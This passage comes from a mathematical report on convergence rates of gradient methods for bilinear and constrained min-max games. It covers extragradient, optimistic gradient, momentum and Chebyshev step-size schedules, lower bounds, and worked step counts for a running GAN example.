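steps. (The theorem as printed fixes β alone, but the proof needs the product βγ.) As α tends to zero, this gives 276,000 steps on the running example, where the method actually takes 138,000. The κ⁴ comes from the same loose estimate as in Liang and Stokes's bound.

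Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Adaptive Composite Gradient*, object that real training doesn't follow a circle at constant speed. If the gradient's length changes between steps, the difference of two gradients can point away from the equilibrium. The correction can also be misdirected on a bilinear game with several singular values, because each pair of parameters has its own circle and the correction −J²z is proportional to σ² in each. In the running example, an equal displacement in the weak direction receives a hundredth of the correction, so the combined correction does not point straight at the solution even when it points to the centre of every circle.

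## Speed limits and the methods that reach them

Almost every method considered so far needs on the order of κ² gradient calls. The exception is restarted extragradient, which needs on the order of κ. A lower bound shows that no first-order method can improve on order κ, and several methods achieve this, including GDA with a suitable schedule of positive and negative step sizes.

### Polynomials in J

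Azizian and colleagues call a method first-order if z_t always equals z_0 plus a linear combination of the gradients F(z_0), …, F(z_{t−1}). Simultaneous GDA, momentum and the optimistic gradient fit this definition, and so does extragradient if its trial points count as iterates. Adam doesn't fit, because it rescales each coordinate separately.

With the solution at the origin, F(z_0) = Jz_0, and each later gradient applies J once more to a combination of earlier iterates. By induction,

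z_t = p(J)z_0,

where p is a polynomial of degree at most t with p(0) = 1. For t steps of simultaneous GDA, p(λ) = (1 − ηλ)^t. For t iterations of extragradient, p(λ) = (1 − ηλ + η²λ²)^t, which has degree 2t because each iteration makes two calls.

Since J is normal with eigenvalues ±iσ, the worst-case error factor equals the largest value of |p(iσ)| over the singular values. A fast method therefore corresponds to a polynomial p that equals 1 at zero and is small at the points ±iσ. If we know every singular value, we can choose p to be zero at all of these points. On the running example, the polynomial (1 + λ²)(1 + 100λ²) vanishes at ±i and ±0.1i, so a method with these coefficients reaches the solution in four calls. In a large game, we can hope to know at most an interval [σmin, σmax] that contains all the singular values. The bounds below are for the worst game with singular values in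 that interval.

### The lower bound

Suppose that a method fixes its coefficients in advance, knowing only σmin and σmax. Separating the even and odd powers of its polynomial gives

p(iσ) = P(σ²) + iσS(σ²),

where P and S have real coefficients and P(0) = 1. The second term is imaginary, so |p(iσ)| ≥ |P(σ²)|. The odd powers can only increase the error, and after n calls the degree of P is at most n/2.

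It remains to find how small P can be on the interval [σmin², σmax²]. The best polynomial of degree m is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, whose peaks on the interval all have the same height. With q = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), that height is

R_m = 2q^m/(1 + q^(2m)).

So for every such method there is a game on which the error after 2m calls is at least R_m times its starting value. Since R_m is at least q^m, no such method can guarantee a rate faster than √q = √((κ − 1)/(κ + 1)) per call. Azizian and colleagues derive the √q bound from a theorem on how polynomial maps change the best attainable rate.

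For κ = 10, the bound is 0.9045 per call, so a millionfold reduction takes at least 138 calls. Under the exact expression, the minimum rises to 146 calls, because R_72 is 1.06 × 10^(−6) and R_73 is 0.87 × 10^(−6). For κ = 100, the minimum is 1,452 calls, about ten times as many, while extragradient with equal steps goes from 5,610 calls to about 553,000.

Alternating methods are not polynomials in J, because they treat the players differently. Shugart and Altschuler extend the bound to them using the game σxy, with y starting at its solution. The error in x can then affect later values of x only through y. Each pass from x to y and back takes two steps and contributes one factor of σ², so x_t = P(σ²)x_0, where P is a polynomial of degree at most t/2 with P(0) = 1, whatever coefficients the two players use. The Chebyshev argument then applies as before. Shugart and Altschuler count an alternating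 update, in which x moves and then y, as two steps. This report counts it as one gradient call, so the theorem's lower bound for alternating methods is 73 calls instead of 146. The fastest alternating method described above takes 1,382.

Ibrahim, Azizian and colleagues (2020) derive a bound of the same order by a different argument in *Linear Lower Bounds and Conditioning of Differentiable Games*. They construct a game with infinitely many parameters, where A has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and just above it. A method that starts from zero can change only one new coordinate per player at each step, even if the step makes two gradient calls. Every coordinate of the solution is nonzero, so the untouched coordinates keep the error above q^(t+1) times its starting value after t steps. For κ = 10 this means at least 68 steps, or 136 calls. The bound holds on this one fixed game for every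 method here, including methods that adjust their coefficients as they run, but the game is infinite. For finite games, Ibrahim and colleagues report only that they found none that contradicted the bound.

They also prove a bound for finite games. If a method combines the last k iterates with fixed coefficients and meets a further technical condition, its exponent is at least

(κ^(1/k) − 1)/(κ^(1/k) + 1).

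For the optimistic gradient, k = 2 and the bound on the running example is 0.52, which means at least 22 steps. The method needs about 8,270. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every quadratic game, including games in which the players don't interact. Those are ordinary minimisation problems, which methods with memory can solve much faster. Older lower bounds, which do not involve κ, hold only while the number of steps is less than half the number of parameters.

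### Momentum on a real spectrum

In minimisation, momentum reduces the number of steps from the order of the condition number to the order of its square root. It fails on bilinear games because of where their eigenvalues lie. The heavy-ball method converges exactly when all the eigenvalues of the field lie inside an ellipse in the complex plane that depends on the step size and the momentum coefficient. Zero is never inside this ellipse, because a direction with eigenvalue zero has no gradient to move it. But any ellipse that contains a bilinear game's eigenvalues iσ and −iσ also contains their midpoint, zero. For equal coefficients, this proves Zhang and Yu's result that momentum with simultaneous updates never converges on a bilinear game.

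Azizian and colleagues therefore change the field before applying momentum. They compute

G(z) = [F(z − ηF(z)) − F(z)]/η,

which takes two gradient calls. On a bilinear game G(z) = J'Jz for any η, which is the gradient of ½|F(z)|². The eigenvalues of G are σ², all real and positive, so momentum needs only on the order of κ iterations. With step size 4/(σmax + σmin)² and momentum coefficient q², the exponent is q per iteration, or √q per call, which equals the lower bound.

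On the running example the exponent implies 138 calls, but repeated eigenvalues raise the worst case from two equal starting points to 190. Coefficients that change during the run remove most of this delay. The Chebyshev polynomials T_m satisfy T_{m+1}(x) = 2xT_m(x) − T_{m−1}(x), and substituting this recurrence gives the method

z_{m+1} = z_m − α_m G(z_m) + β_m(z_m − z_{m−1}),

α_m = 4T_m(ξ)/[(σmax² − σmin²)T_{m+1}(ξ)], β_m = T_{m−1}(ξ)/T_{m+1}(ξ),

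where ξ = (κ² + 1)/(κ² − 1) and the first iteration is a plain step of size 2/(σmax² + σmin²). Golub and Varga analysed this scheme for linear systems in 1961. Its error after m iterations is at most R_m times the starting error, for every m, so it reaches the target in 146 calls without knowing in advance when it will stop. As m grows, α_m and β_m approach the constant values above.

A method that is optimal in the worst case may not be best on typical games. In *Average-case Acceleration for Bilinear Games and Normal Matrices*, Domingo-Enrich, Pedregosa and Scieur (2020) minimise the expected squared distance over a random choice of game. The optimal method is again momentum on G with changing coefficients, and it is optimal after every iteration, not only in the limit. Choosing its coefficients requires knowing the whole distribution of singular values, not just two bounds. The paper gives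 explicit coefficients for large rectangular matrices with independent random entries. These coefficients converge to the heavy-ball values above, so the average-case and worst-case methods coincide in the long run.

Stepping along the differenced field −G can diverge when a player's own loss has curvature. Shugart and Altschuler consider the game in which x minimises x² and y has no effect. Here F = (2x, 0), so G = (−4x, 0), and stepping along −G moves x away from the minimum exponentially fast, although plain gradient descent solves this problem.

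### Extragradient with momentum

Azizian and colleagues also apply momentum to extragradient itself:

z_{t+1} = z_t − αF(z_t − ηF(z_t)) + β(z_t − z_{t−1}).

The field now has eigenvalues ησ² ± iσ, so a long trial step η makes the real part large relative to the imaginary part. Azizian and colleagues show that momentum still gives the faster rate for complex eigenvalues with real parts between μ and L if they fit in an ellipse whose half-height is at most about √(μL). Here √(μL) = ησminσmax and the imaginary parts reach σmax, so the trial step has to be at least about 1/σmin. The update step α must be about σmin/σmax², which is smaller than the trial step by a factor of order κ². The resulting rate is about 1 − 0.41/κ per iteration.

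The trial step printed in their proposition is too small by a factor of √2. With the factor restored, the running example has η = 10.0, α = 0.175 and β = 0.752, and the exponent is 0.9594. That implies 334 iterations, or 668 calls. The printed value leads to about 870.

Longer trial steps bring the method closer to the lower bound but make it more sensitive to the other two coefficients, α and β. When η = 100 and α and β have the values that are ideal for momentum on G (with α divided by η), the exponent implies 474 calls. Reducing α by 6% and raising β by 2% cuts this to 180. The ideal values for G produce repeated eigenvalues, and a small imaginary perturbation of size ε can move a repeated eigenvalue by as much as √ε.

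Adding momentum to consensus optimisation also gives order κ, as Azizian and colleagues prove.

### Slingshot step sizes

Shugart and Altschuler reach the lower bound without momentum or trial steps. If x uses step size α and y uses β, a GDA step multiplies areas in the plane of each small game by 1 + αβσ². Areas can only shrink if some steps have αβ < 0, so one player must sometimes step backwards. In the "slingshot" schedule, x uses step size h while y uses −h, and on the next step they exchange signs:

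x_1 = x_0 − hAy_0, y_1 = y_0 − hA'x_0,

x_2 = x_1 + hAy_1, y_2 = y_1 + hA'x_1.

In effect, both players lower f on the first step and both raise it on the second. Substituting the first line into the second cancels the terms of order h and leaves

x_2 = (I − h²AA')x_0, y_2 = (I − h²A'A)y_0.

Each step can increase the distance by a factor of up to 1 + hσmax, but the two steps together shrink it in every direction if h is below √2/σmax. Two steps of GDA equal one gradient descent step on ½|F|² with step size h². Unlike the correspondence for the differenced field G, this one still holds when the players' own losses are quadratic, because the steps follow ±∇f rather than F.

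The best constant h satisfies h² = 2/(σmax² + σmin²). With this choice, each pair multiplies the distance by at most (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1). On the running example this takes 691 pairs, or 1,382 calls. Extragradient with a very small update step has the same rate.

Changing h from pair to pair does much better. After T pairs, the error along a singular direction has been multiplied by

P(σ²) = (1 − h_0²σ²)(1 − h_1²σ²)…(1 − h_{T−1}²σ²),

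so each pair removes the error completely at one value of σ², namely 1/h_t². Shugart and Altschuler place these zeros at the roots of the Chebyshev polynomial:

1/h_t² = (σmax² + σmin²)/2 + ((σmax² − σmin²)/2)·cos((2t + 1)π/(2T)), for t = 0, …, T − 1.

Then P is the optimal polynomial from the lower bound, and

‖z_{2T}‖ ≤ R_T‖z_0‖.

R_T is less than 2q^T, so the finite-time constant is at most 2. This factor of 2 accounts for the difference between the 138 calls implied by the exponent and the 146 that the schedule takes. In the running example, T = 73 and h ranges from 1.0 to 9.9. The singular values 1 and 0.1 are at the ends of the interval, where the Chebyshev polynomial reaches its maximum magnitude on the interval, so the distance is multiplied by exactly R_73 from every starting point.

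### What the schedule needs to know

The schedule requires bounds on the singular values and the total number of steps. Underestimating the largest singular value does far more harm than overestimating the smallest. Suppose the schedule for [0.1, 1] runs on a game whose smallest singular value is 0.05. After 146 steps, the error in that direction has shrunk only about sevenfold. If instead the largest singular value is 1.01, the error in that direction has grown about 440-fold, because the polynomial rises steeply outside the interval. Widening the interval is the safe choice, but the number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the assumed κ. A schedule for [0.05, 1.1] takes 320 calls.

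Not knowing when training will stop matters less, because one can repeat a shorter schedule, though the bound holds only at the end of each repetition. A cycle of 20 steps shrinks the distance to 26% of its value, so 11 cycles, or 220 calls, are enough. However, the cycle can't be much shorter than κ. For T well below κ, R_T is about 1 − 2T²/κ², so a fixed cycle length still needs order κ² calls, though with a smaller constant. Azizian and colleagues similarly found, in their analysis of extragradient, that a method using only the last iterate gains little from extra trial steps.

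Another way to avoid fixing the number of steps is to draw 1/h_t² at random for each pair, from the arcsine distribution on [σmin², σmax²]. Shugart and Altschuler prove that the exponent is again q per pair with probability 1, but only asymptotically. They recommend the deterministic schedule because the random one appears more sensitive to rounding errors.

The order of the steps makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it matters on a computer because of rounding. If the 73 pairs start with the largest h, the error in the strong direction of the running example grows to about 10³¹ times its initial size before it shrinks. In a game whose singular directions don't line up with the coordinates, rounding errors made at that size would also enter the weak direction, where the remaining short steps would barely reduce them. Shugart and Altschuler take a remedy from quadratic minimisation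 that interleaves short steps with long ones. For four pairs, numbered from 0 for the shortest step to 3 for the longest, the order is 0, 3, 1, 2. A doubling rule extends this order to longer schedules, so the number of pairs must be a power of two. On the running example, three repetitions of a 32-pair schedule reach the target in 192 calls.

The Chebyshev schedule is optimal only because the gradients are linear. Shugart and Altschuler give a convex counterexample in which x minimises a function equal to x²/2 near zero and |x| − ½ further out. Where the function is straight, its gradient is constant, so the forward and backward steps cancel exactly and x never reaches the minimum. For general convex-concave games, they use a different schedule with positive net movement. In each pair of steps, one player steps back by h and then forward by h, while the other steps forward once and then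 stays still, and a coin toss decides which player is which. If the gradient changes at rate at most L and h < 1/(3L), then over T pairs

(1/T) Σ E‖F(z_{2t})‖² ≤ 2‖z_0 − z*‖²/(h²(1 − 3Lh)T).

This bounds the average over the run, and therefore the best iterate, but not the last one.

### Methods that adapt their coefficients

All the fast methods above need σmin and σmax. Krylov methods avoid this by choosing their coefficients from the gradients they observe. A bilinear game is a system of linear equations, so solvers for such systems apply directly. One version of the conjugate gradient method starts with d = J'F(z) and repeats

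z ← z − (|F(z)|²/|d|²)d, d ← J'F(z) + βd,

where β is the new value of |F(z)|² divided by the old one. Since J' = −J, it can compute J'F(z) as F(z) − F(z + F(z)), so each iteration makes two gradient calls. Its iterate is the closest point to the solution among all those that the same search directions can reach.

If A is invertible and has d distinct singular values σ, the product of the factors 1 + λ²/σ², one for each value, is a polynomial of degree 2d that vanishes at every eigenvalue of J. The method therefore finds the exact solution within 2d calls if there is no rounding error. It solves the running example, where the singular values are 1 and 0.1, in four calls and does not need those values as input.

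This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns the worst game in a class. Shugart and Altschuler note that a stronger theorem from quadratic minimisation extends the bound R_T to adaptive methods. The hard games for those methods must have more than T distinct singular values, and the running example has only two.

It also doesn't settle how to train a GAN. The bilinear model of a network with millions of parameters can have millions of distinct singular values, so training would end long before the method reached the exact solution. Until then, the worst case is still of order κ. Rounding errors also delay or prevent exact termination. Most importantly, the method calculates the gradient at a new point from gradients at old ones, which works only if F is linear and stays the same from one call to the next. Azizian and colleagues discuss Anderson acceleration, a related technique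 that combines past iterates automatically and, with regularisation, extends to nonlinear problems. They note that even on linear problems, it can't beat the worst-case bounds while the number of iterations is below the dimension.

### All methods on the running example

The table gives the number of gradient calls for reducing the last iterate's distance to the solution by a factor of one million, with κ = 10. Asymptotic counts are calculated from the exponent alone. Finite-time counts are enough from any starting point or, for methods with memory, from any two starting points that are equal. Each method uses its best step size for the stated form unless the table says otherwise. A dash means that the analyses above give no explicit constant for that setting.

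| Method | Asymptotic | Finite-time |
|---|---|---|
| GDA, simultaneous | diverges | diverges |
| GDA, alternating | cycles | cycles |
| Optimistic gradient, simultaneous | 8,270 | 9,500 |
| Negative momentum, alternating (−1/2 and 0) | 6,210 | – |
| Centripetal acceleration, simultaneous | 6,100 | – |
| Extragradient, equal steps | 5,610 | 5,610 |
| Negative momentum, alternating (−0.2 for both) | 4,650 | – |
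| Optimistic gradient, alternating | 3,110 | – |
| Extragradient, equal steps, alternating | 2,760 | – |
| Past gradient for x only, alternating | 1,382 | 1,540 |
| Extragradient or consensus optimisation, very small update step | 1,382 | 1,382 |
| Slingshot GDA, constant h | 1,382 | 1,382 |
| Extragradient with momentum, η = 10 | 668 | – |
| Extragradient with momentum, η = 100 | 180 | – |
| Heavy ball on the differenced field G | 138 | 190 |
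| Chebyshev momentum on G | 138 | 146 |
| Slingshot GDA, Chebyshev schedule | 138 | 146 |
| Lower bound, preset coefficients and simultaneous updates | 138 | 146 |
| Conjugate gradients, exact arithmetic | – | 4 |

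## Singular and constrained games

The step counts so far assume that A is invertible, but in a GAN's bilinear model it may not be. If the two networks have different numbers of parameters, A is not square, and one player can move in some directions without changing x'Ay.

### Zero and nearly zero singular values

Along a singular direction with σ = 0, the gradient field is zero, so the methods above leave that component of z unchanged. If the game has a solution, every point that differs from it only in such components is also a solution. The iterates therefore approach the solution nearest to the starting point, at a rate determined by the smallest nonzero singular value. Adding a third pair of parameters with σ = 0 to the running example would not change any of its counts.

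The generator can still be wrong after this kind of convergence. Suppose the discriminator in the Gaussian GAN first multiplies the data by a matrix that drops the third coordinate. It cannot detect an error in the third mean, so θ₃ never changes. The iterates reach a solution of the game at the usual rate, but the generated data keep the wrong mean.

If instead the generator cannot shift the third coordinate, the game has no solution, because the objective contains a term w₃v₃ that only the discriminator controls. Under GDA, extragradient and the optimistic gradient method, w₃ changes by ηv₃ at every step and never converges. In general, x'Ay + b'x + c'y has a saddle point only if b lies in the range of A and c in the range of A'.

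A tiny singular value requires more steps than a zero one. With σ = 0.001 for the third pair, κ rises to 1,000, and extragradient with its best equal steps needs about 55 million gradient calls instead of 5,610. The count jumps because error is measured by distance, and every position along the third direction is a solution at σ = 0, while only one is at σ = 0.001. The gradient norm doesn't jump, because an error of 1 in that direction adds only 0.001 to it. A useful guarantee for all matrices at once therefore has to bound the gradient norm, or the duality gap over a bounded region.

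Randomness in A makes exact singularity unlikely, but A can still be badly conditioned. Smoothed analysis starts with the worst possible n×n matrix and adds independent normal noise with a small standard deviation δ to each entry. If the smallest singular value σmin is below ε, some column lies within √n·ε of the span of the others. Given the other columns, the probability that a particular column is that close is at most 0.8√n·ε/δ. Summing over the columns, the probability that σmin is below ε is at most 0.8n^(3/2)ε/δ. For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this argument guarantees with 99% probability only that σmin exceeds about 10^(−7). With σmax near 1, κ² could still be around 10^14.

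### The worst singular value at each step count

For small ησ, the error decays at nearly the same speed under extragradient as under the optimistic gradient. After T steps, a direction σ therefore contributes about

σ·exp(−η²σ²T/2)

times the starting distance to the gradient norm. As before, this is largest at σ = 1/(η√T), where its derivative, (1 − η²σ²T)exp(−η²σ²T/2), is zero. The maximum is 1/(η√(eT)). Directions with a smaller σ produce little gradient, and in directions with a larger σ the error has already decayed.

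For extragradient, the same calculation gives a finite-time bound. Let ησmax = 1/√2 and s = ησ. Each step multiplies the squared error by 1 − s² + s⁴, which is at most 1 − s²/2. The squared gradient norm is therefore at most the maximum of σ²exp(−η²σ²T/2) times the squared starting distance, and that maximum is 2/(eη²T). Hence

‖F(z_T)‖ ≤ 1.22·σmax‖z_0 − z*‖/√T

for every T and every A that allows a solution, singular or not.

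The optimistic gradient converges linearly on each game in this family, but the worst case over the family is sublinear because the worst game changes with T. With σmax = 1, the hardest singular value is about 0.14 at T = 100 and 0.014 at T = 10,000. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis explain in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* that the linear rate holds for a fixed game as T grows, while the error can be of order 1/√T if the game is chosen after T is fixed.

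### Why the last iterate is slower than the average

Golowich and colleagues prove that a whole class of methods is stuck at 1/√T. A method belongs to the class if every iteration multiplies the error by the same polynomial in J, of degree k. Extragradient with a constant step has k = 2. The class also includes methods with more trial steps and methods that cycle through k step sizes. For every T, some bilinear game with singular values at most L and starting distance D leaves such a method with

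‖F(z_T)‖ ≥ LD/(k√(20T)).

The hard game is x'(νI)y. All its singular values equal ν, so κ = 1, and a method tuned to ν would solve it quickly. The game is hard because the method's coefficients are fixed before ν is chosen. As in the proof of the lower bound of order κ, the proof drops the odd powers of the polynomial and then shows that the remaining real polynomial cannot be small enough at every ν.

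The average of the same iterates does better. Each extragradient step multiplies the error along σ by λ = 1 − s² + is, so the average over T iterates multiplies it by

(1 + λ + … + λ^(T−1))/T = (1 − λ^T)/(T(1 − λ)).

For s ≤ 1, |λ| is at most 1 and |1 − λ| is at least ησ, so this factor is at most 2/(ησT). Its contribution to the gradient norm is σ times this factor, which cancels the σ in the denominator. The average therefore has a gradient norm of at most 2/(ηT) times the starting distance on every bilinear game. The average does better because iterates on opposite sides of the solution cancel, even in directions where they have barely moved towards it.

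On a single well-conditioned game, the ranking reverses and the last iterate converges faster than the average. In the running example, the last iterate takes 2,805 iterations to reduce the distance by a factor of one million, while the average takes about 10 million.

Golowich and colleagues also show that shrinking the step size during training can't improve extragradient's 1/√T rate. Wu and colleagues obtained a rate of T^(−0.577) for the optimistic gradient, which is consistent with this result because their schedule includes occasional very long steps.

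Golowich and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound for methods that combine several past iterates with fixed coefficients, including the optimistic gradient. This bound also uses bilinear games and is of order 1/√T, but its constant depends on the method, and it holds only once T is large enough for that method. They could prove only a bound of order 1/T with one constant for all such methods. Their argument can't improve this to 1/√T because a method that uses past iterates can tune its momentum to a known range of curvatures, which postpones the slow phase.

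### Upper bounds beyond bilinear games

The 1/√T rate also holds for convex-concave games when F is L-Lipschitz, which for a bilinear game means σmax ≤ L. In convex-concave games F is monotone, meaning that (F(z) − F(z'))'(z − z') ≥ 0 for any points z and z'. Golowich and colleagues first proved the rate for extragradient, under the extra assumption that the Jacobian of F is Lipschitz. They use an older argument to show that at least one of the first T iterates has a small gradient, then prove that the gradient norm grows by a factor of at most 1 + O(1/T) at each later step.

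They believed that the assumption on the Jacobian was necessary. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, proved the same order without it. Their paper also contains a short argument for bilinear games. Extragradient is a plain gradient step on the field G(z) = F(z − ηF(z)). Along a singular direction, the squared length of G is σ² + η²σ⁴ times the squared error, and z'G(z) is ησ² times the squared error. For ησmax ≤ 1 it follows that

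‖G(z)‖² ≤ (2/η) z'G(z).

For a linear field, this inequality is equivalent to cocoercivity. Under cocoercivity, ordinary gradient descent converges at the required rate if its step is at most η/2. However, Gorbunov and colleagues show that G can lose this property when F is monotone but not linear, so the general proof needed a different argument.

They found it by computer, with a technique called performance estimation. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel, 2022) used the same technique for the optimistic gradient. A solver maximises the final gradient norm over the values that F could take at the points the method visits, subject to the monotonicity and Lipschitz inequalities between every pair of points. The numerical solutions suggested a 1/√T rate and helped identify a quantity that never increases,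 which gives a proof for every T.

Their proof also improved the constants. On a bilinear game, the earlier theorem for the optimistic gradient gives a bound of 9,000·LD/√T, while the new one gives 11.1·LD/√(T + 32). This reduces the number of steps needed to guarantee the same target by a factor of more than 600,000.

### Anchoring

A last iterate can match the average if the method's coefficients change over time. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, add to extragradient an anchor, a pull back towards the starting point that weakens as training goes on:

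w = z_k + (z_0 − z_k)/(k + 2) − αF(z_k),

z_{k+1} = z_k + (z_0 − z_k)/(k + 2) − αF(w).

It may seem odd to pull the parameters back to where they began, but the continuous-time version, z' = −F(z) + (z_0 − z)/t, shows why it works. In the game σab, with the pair written as a complex number c, the solution of this equation is

c(t) = (1/t) ∫ e^(iσu) c_0 du, integrated from u = 0 to t.

Without the anchor, the pair would rotate around the solution as e^(iσu)c_0. The anchored pair is the average of that orbit. Its distance from the solution is at most 2/(σt) times the starting distance, and its gradient norm is at most 2/t times the starting distance, whatever σ is.

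For the discrete method on any convex-concave game, Yoon and Ryu bound the gradient norm by 16.2·LD/(k + 1) with the constant step α = 1/(8L). A slowly decreasing step improves the constant to 5.2. They also prove that 1/T is the best possible order for deterministic methods that use only gradients, including alternating and adaptive ones. For any such method and any number of gradient calls T, there is a bilinear game on which the gradient norm is at least LD/(T + 1), but this game must have at least 3T + 2 parameters per player.

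| Method | Bound on ‖F(z_T)‖/(LD), bilinear games |
|---|---|
| Extragradient, Golowich and colleagues | at most 60/√T |
| Extragradient, lower bound | at least 0.11/√T for some game |
| Optimistic gradient, Golowich and colleagues | at most 9,000/√T |
| Optimistic gradient, Gorbunov and colleagues | at most 11.1/√(T + 32) |
| Anchored extragradient, Yoon and Ryu | at most 5.2/(T + 1) |
| Any deterministic gradient method, T calls | at least 1/(T + 1) for some game |

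Anchoring is a poor choice when κ is small. Its distance to the solution eventually shrinks as 1/(ασk) times the starting distance, so it never reaches a linear rate. With α = 1/(8σmax), the running example takes about 80 million iterations. Gorbunov and colleagues argue for simpler methods because the optimistic gradient converges sublinearly on hard games and linearly on easy ones under the same step-size rule, so users don't need to know in advance which kind of game they have.

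They also warn that an anchor can hold training at a bad point. Their example is a network that multiplies its input by three weights in turn. When all three weights are zero, the gradient and its first derivatives vanish, although the error may be large. If training starts close enough to this point with a small step size, the anchored method converges to it. Extragradient and the optimistic gradient escape it from almost every such starting point.

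### Weight clipping as a constraint

The original Wasserstein GAN clips each discriminator weight to [−c, c], which projects the weight vector onto a box. GAN training with clipping is therefore a constrained game.

In the Gaussian GAN, the solution w = 0 lies inside the box, so clipping does nothing near the solution and the unconstrained rates apply there. Clipping matters more in the example where the generator can't shift the third coordinate. It gives that game a solution by stopping w₃, which would otherwise grow forever, at c or −c.

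At that solution the discriminator's gradient in w₃ is still v₃, so the gradient norm no longer measures convergence. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) instead uses the tangent residual, the length of the part of −F(z) that points in directions the constraints allow. It proves that the tangent residual never increases under extragradient, and that a slightly modified version never increases under the optimistic gradient. Standard measures of convergence can rise and fall even on simple bilinear games.

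With a constant step size, extragradient and optimistic gradient both converge at a rate of 1/√T on any closed convex set. The bound depends only on T, L and the starting distance, and matches the lower bounds in all three. The first proof for extragradient relied on a computer-generated polynomial identity of degree 8 in 27 variables, which Cai and colleagues later replaced with a simpler one. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel independently obtained the same order for optimistic gradient, with explicit constants.

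### Flat and curved boundaries

On sets with flat faces, the optimistic gradient also has a linear rate. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*, prove this for every bilinear game in which each player's set is a polytope, such as a box or a set of probabilities. Their method projects both the trial point and the update onto the set. Their condition is that for every non-solution z, with nearest solution z*, some allowed point z' satisfies

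F(z)'(z − z') ≥ C‖z − z*‖·‖z − z'‖

(up to an arbitrarily small loss in C). The left side is the first-order gain from moving towards z', so the condition guarantees that a player pair far from the solution can always make a move with a first-order gain. Without constraints, the best z' lies along −F(z), and the condition becomes ‖F(z)‖ ≥ C‖z − z*‖, where C is the smallest nonzero singular value.

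The proof shows that the squared distance, plus a small correction, falls at each step by an amount proportional to how far the method moves. The condition ensures that the method moves far when it is far from the solution. For η ≤ 1/(8L), the result is

dist(z_t)² ≤ 64·dist(z_1)²·(1 + c)^(−t), c = min(16η²C²/81, 1/2),

where dist is the distance to the nearest solution. With η = 1/(8σmax) and no constraints, c is 1/(324κ²). The running example then has a guarantee of about 1.03 million steps, while the method actually takes about 177,000 at this step size.

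With constraints, C also depends on the shape of the constraint set and on how the payoffs are oriented relative to its faces. Cai and colleagues point out that 1/c can grow exponentially with the dimension. Their own bound, of order 1/√T, is tighter until T is comparable to 1/c.

Curved boundaries can destroy the linear rate. In the counterexample by Wei and colleagues, the objective is x₂y₁ − x₁y₂, and both players choose points (a, b) with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1/4 and a² ≤ b. The solution is the origin for both. If both players are at (a, a²) on the curved edge, each steps by η(a², −a), which points mostly out of the region. The projection keeps only the part of the step along the edge. The edge has direction (1, 2a), so that part changes a by about η(a² − 2a²) = −ηa². Because the decrease is proportional to a², a shrinks like 1/(ηt), whereas a linear rate needs a decrease proportional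 to a. This agrees with their theorem that the squared distance to the solution is at least of order 1/t².

A curved boundary isn't always harmful. A linear discriminator w'x is 1-Lipschitz exactly when ‖w‖ ≤ 1, so the constraint that clipping approximates is a ball. If the generator again can't shift the third coordinate and v₃ > 0, the solution is w = (0, 0, 1), on the surface of the ball. Moving w₁ or w₂ away from zero lowers w₃ and reduces the discriminator's objective by about v₃(w₁² + w₂²)/2. This gives the objective curvature, which produces a linear rate near the solution. In the counterexample, there is no such reduction because F is zero at the solution.

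### Games over probabilities and an open question

In a matrix game each player chooses probabilities, so the theorem for polytopes applies. Wei and colleagues also study the optimistic multiplicative-weights method, which multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. They prove that this method converges linearly with a fixed step size if the equilibrium is unique. On a random 32×32 game, both methods converged linearly, and the optimistic gradient method was generally faster.

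Papers from 2026 give linear rates for other algorithms. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* studies a multiplicative-weights method with a long trial step and a short update step, the same imbalance that speeds up extragradient. It proves a geometric rate up to an approximate equilibrium and, if the equilibrium is unique, from there to the exact one. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues cover harmonic games with any number of players. In these games, a weighted sum of the gains from all single-player deviations is zero at every combination of actions. A two-player zero-sum game is harmonic if it has an equilibrium in which the players use every action. Lazarsfeld and colleagues bound the error by a constant times exp(−γη²t), without assuming a unique equilibrium.

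Li and Huang's analysis of the single-call regret matching described earlier requires every action that the limiting equilibrium doesn't use to be strictly worse than the ones it uses. The local rate then depends on the singular values of the payoff matrix restricted to the actions in use. They also give a test that can confirm, from one round of play, that the linear rate holds from then on. The test succeeded on all 163 of their random games that had a mixed equilibrium satisfying a rank condition for uniqueness.

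The constants in all these rates depend on the payoffs. The August 2026 work on FLBR-MWU lists as an open problem whether a geometric rate can depend only on the game's dimension. The results of Lazarsfeld and colleagues and of Li and Huang don't settle this question, because their rates depend on the individual game.

With a step size η fixed in advance, neither projected extragradient nor projected optimistic gradient can have a geometric rate that depends only on dimension, even with two actions per player. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one pays the other ν if the choices match. At equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability. If a and b are the signed distances of the players' strategies from this equilibrium, the payoff is νab plus a constant. If play starts close enough to the equilibrium, the constraints never bind, and both methods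 behave as in the unconstrained game. Choosing ν = 1/(η√T) then leaves a duality gap of order 1/(η√T) after T steps.

The example does not rule out methods that adjust to the size of the payoffs. Li and Huang's algorithm does so automatically, since multiplying all payoffs and initial regrets by a constant leaves its play unchanged. Without constraints, the conjugate gradient method needs at most 2n calls for an invertible n×n matrix in exact arithmetic, a bound that depends only on dimension. This bound fails with constraints, because projections make the problem nonlinear whenever a player starts or stops using an action.

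## Minibatch noise

All the step counts so far are for exact gradients. GAN training estimates each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of real and generated data. On a bilinear game, the resulting noise can keep extragradient at a fixed distance from the solution or make it diverge. Several modified methods still converge, but much more slowly than without noise.

### Two kinds of noise

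In the Gaussian GAN, minibatch training estimates the discriminator's gradient v − θ as the mean of B real samples minus the mean of B generated ones. The variance of this estimate is 2/B in every coordinate, even at the solution, because two finite samples from the same distribution rarely have equal means. This noise is additive, meaning that its size doesn't depend on the parameters.

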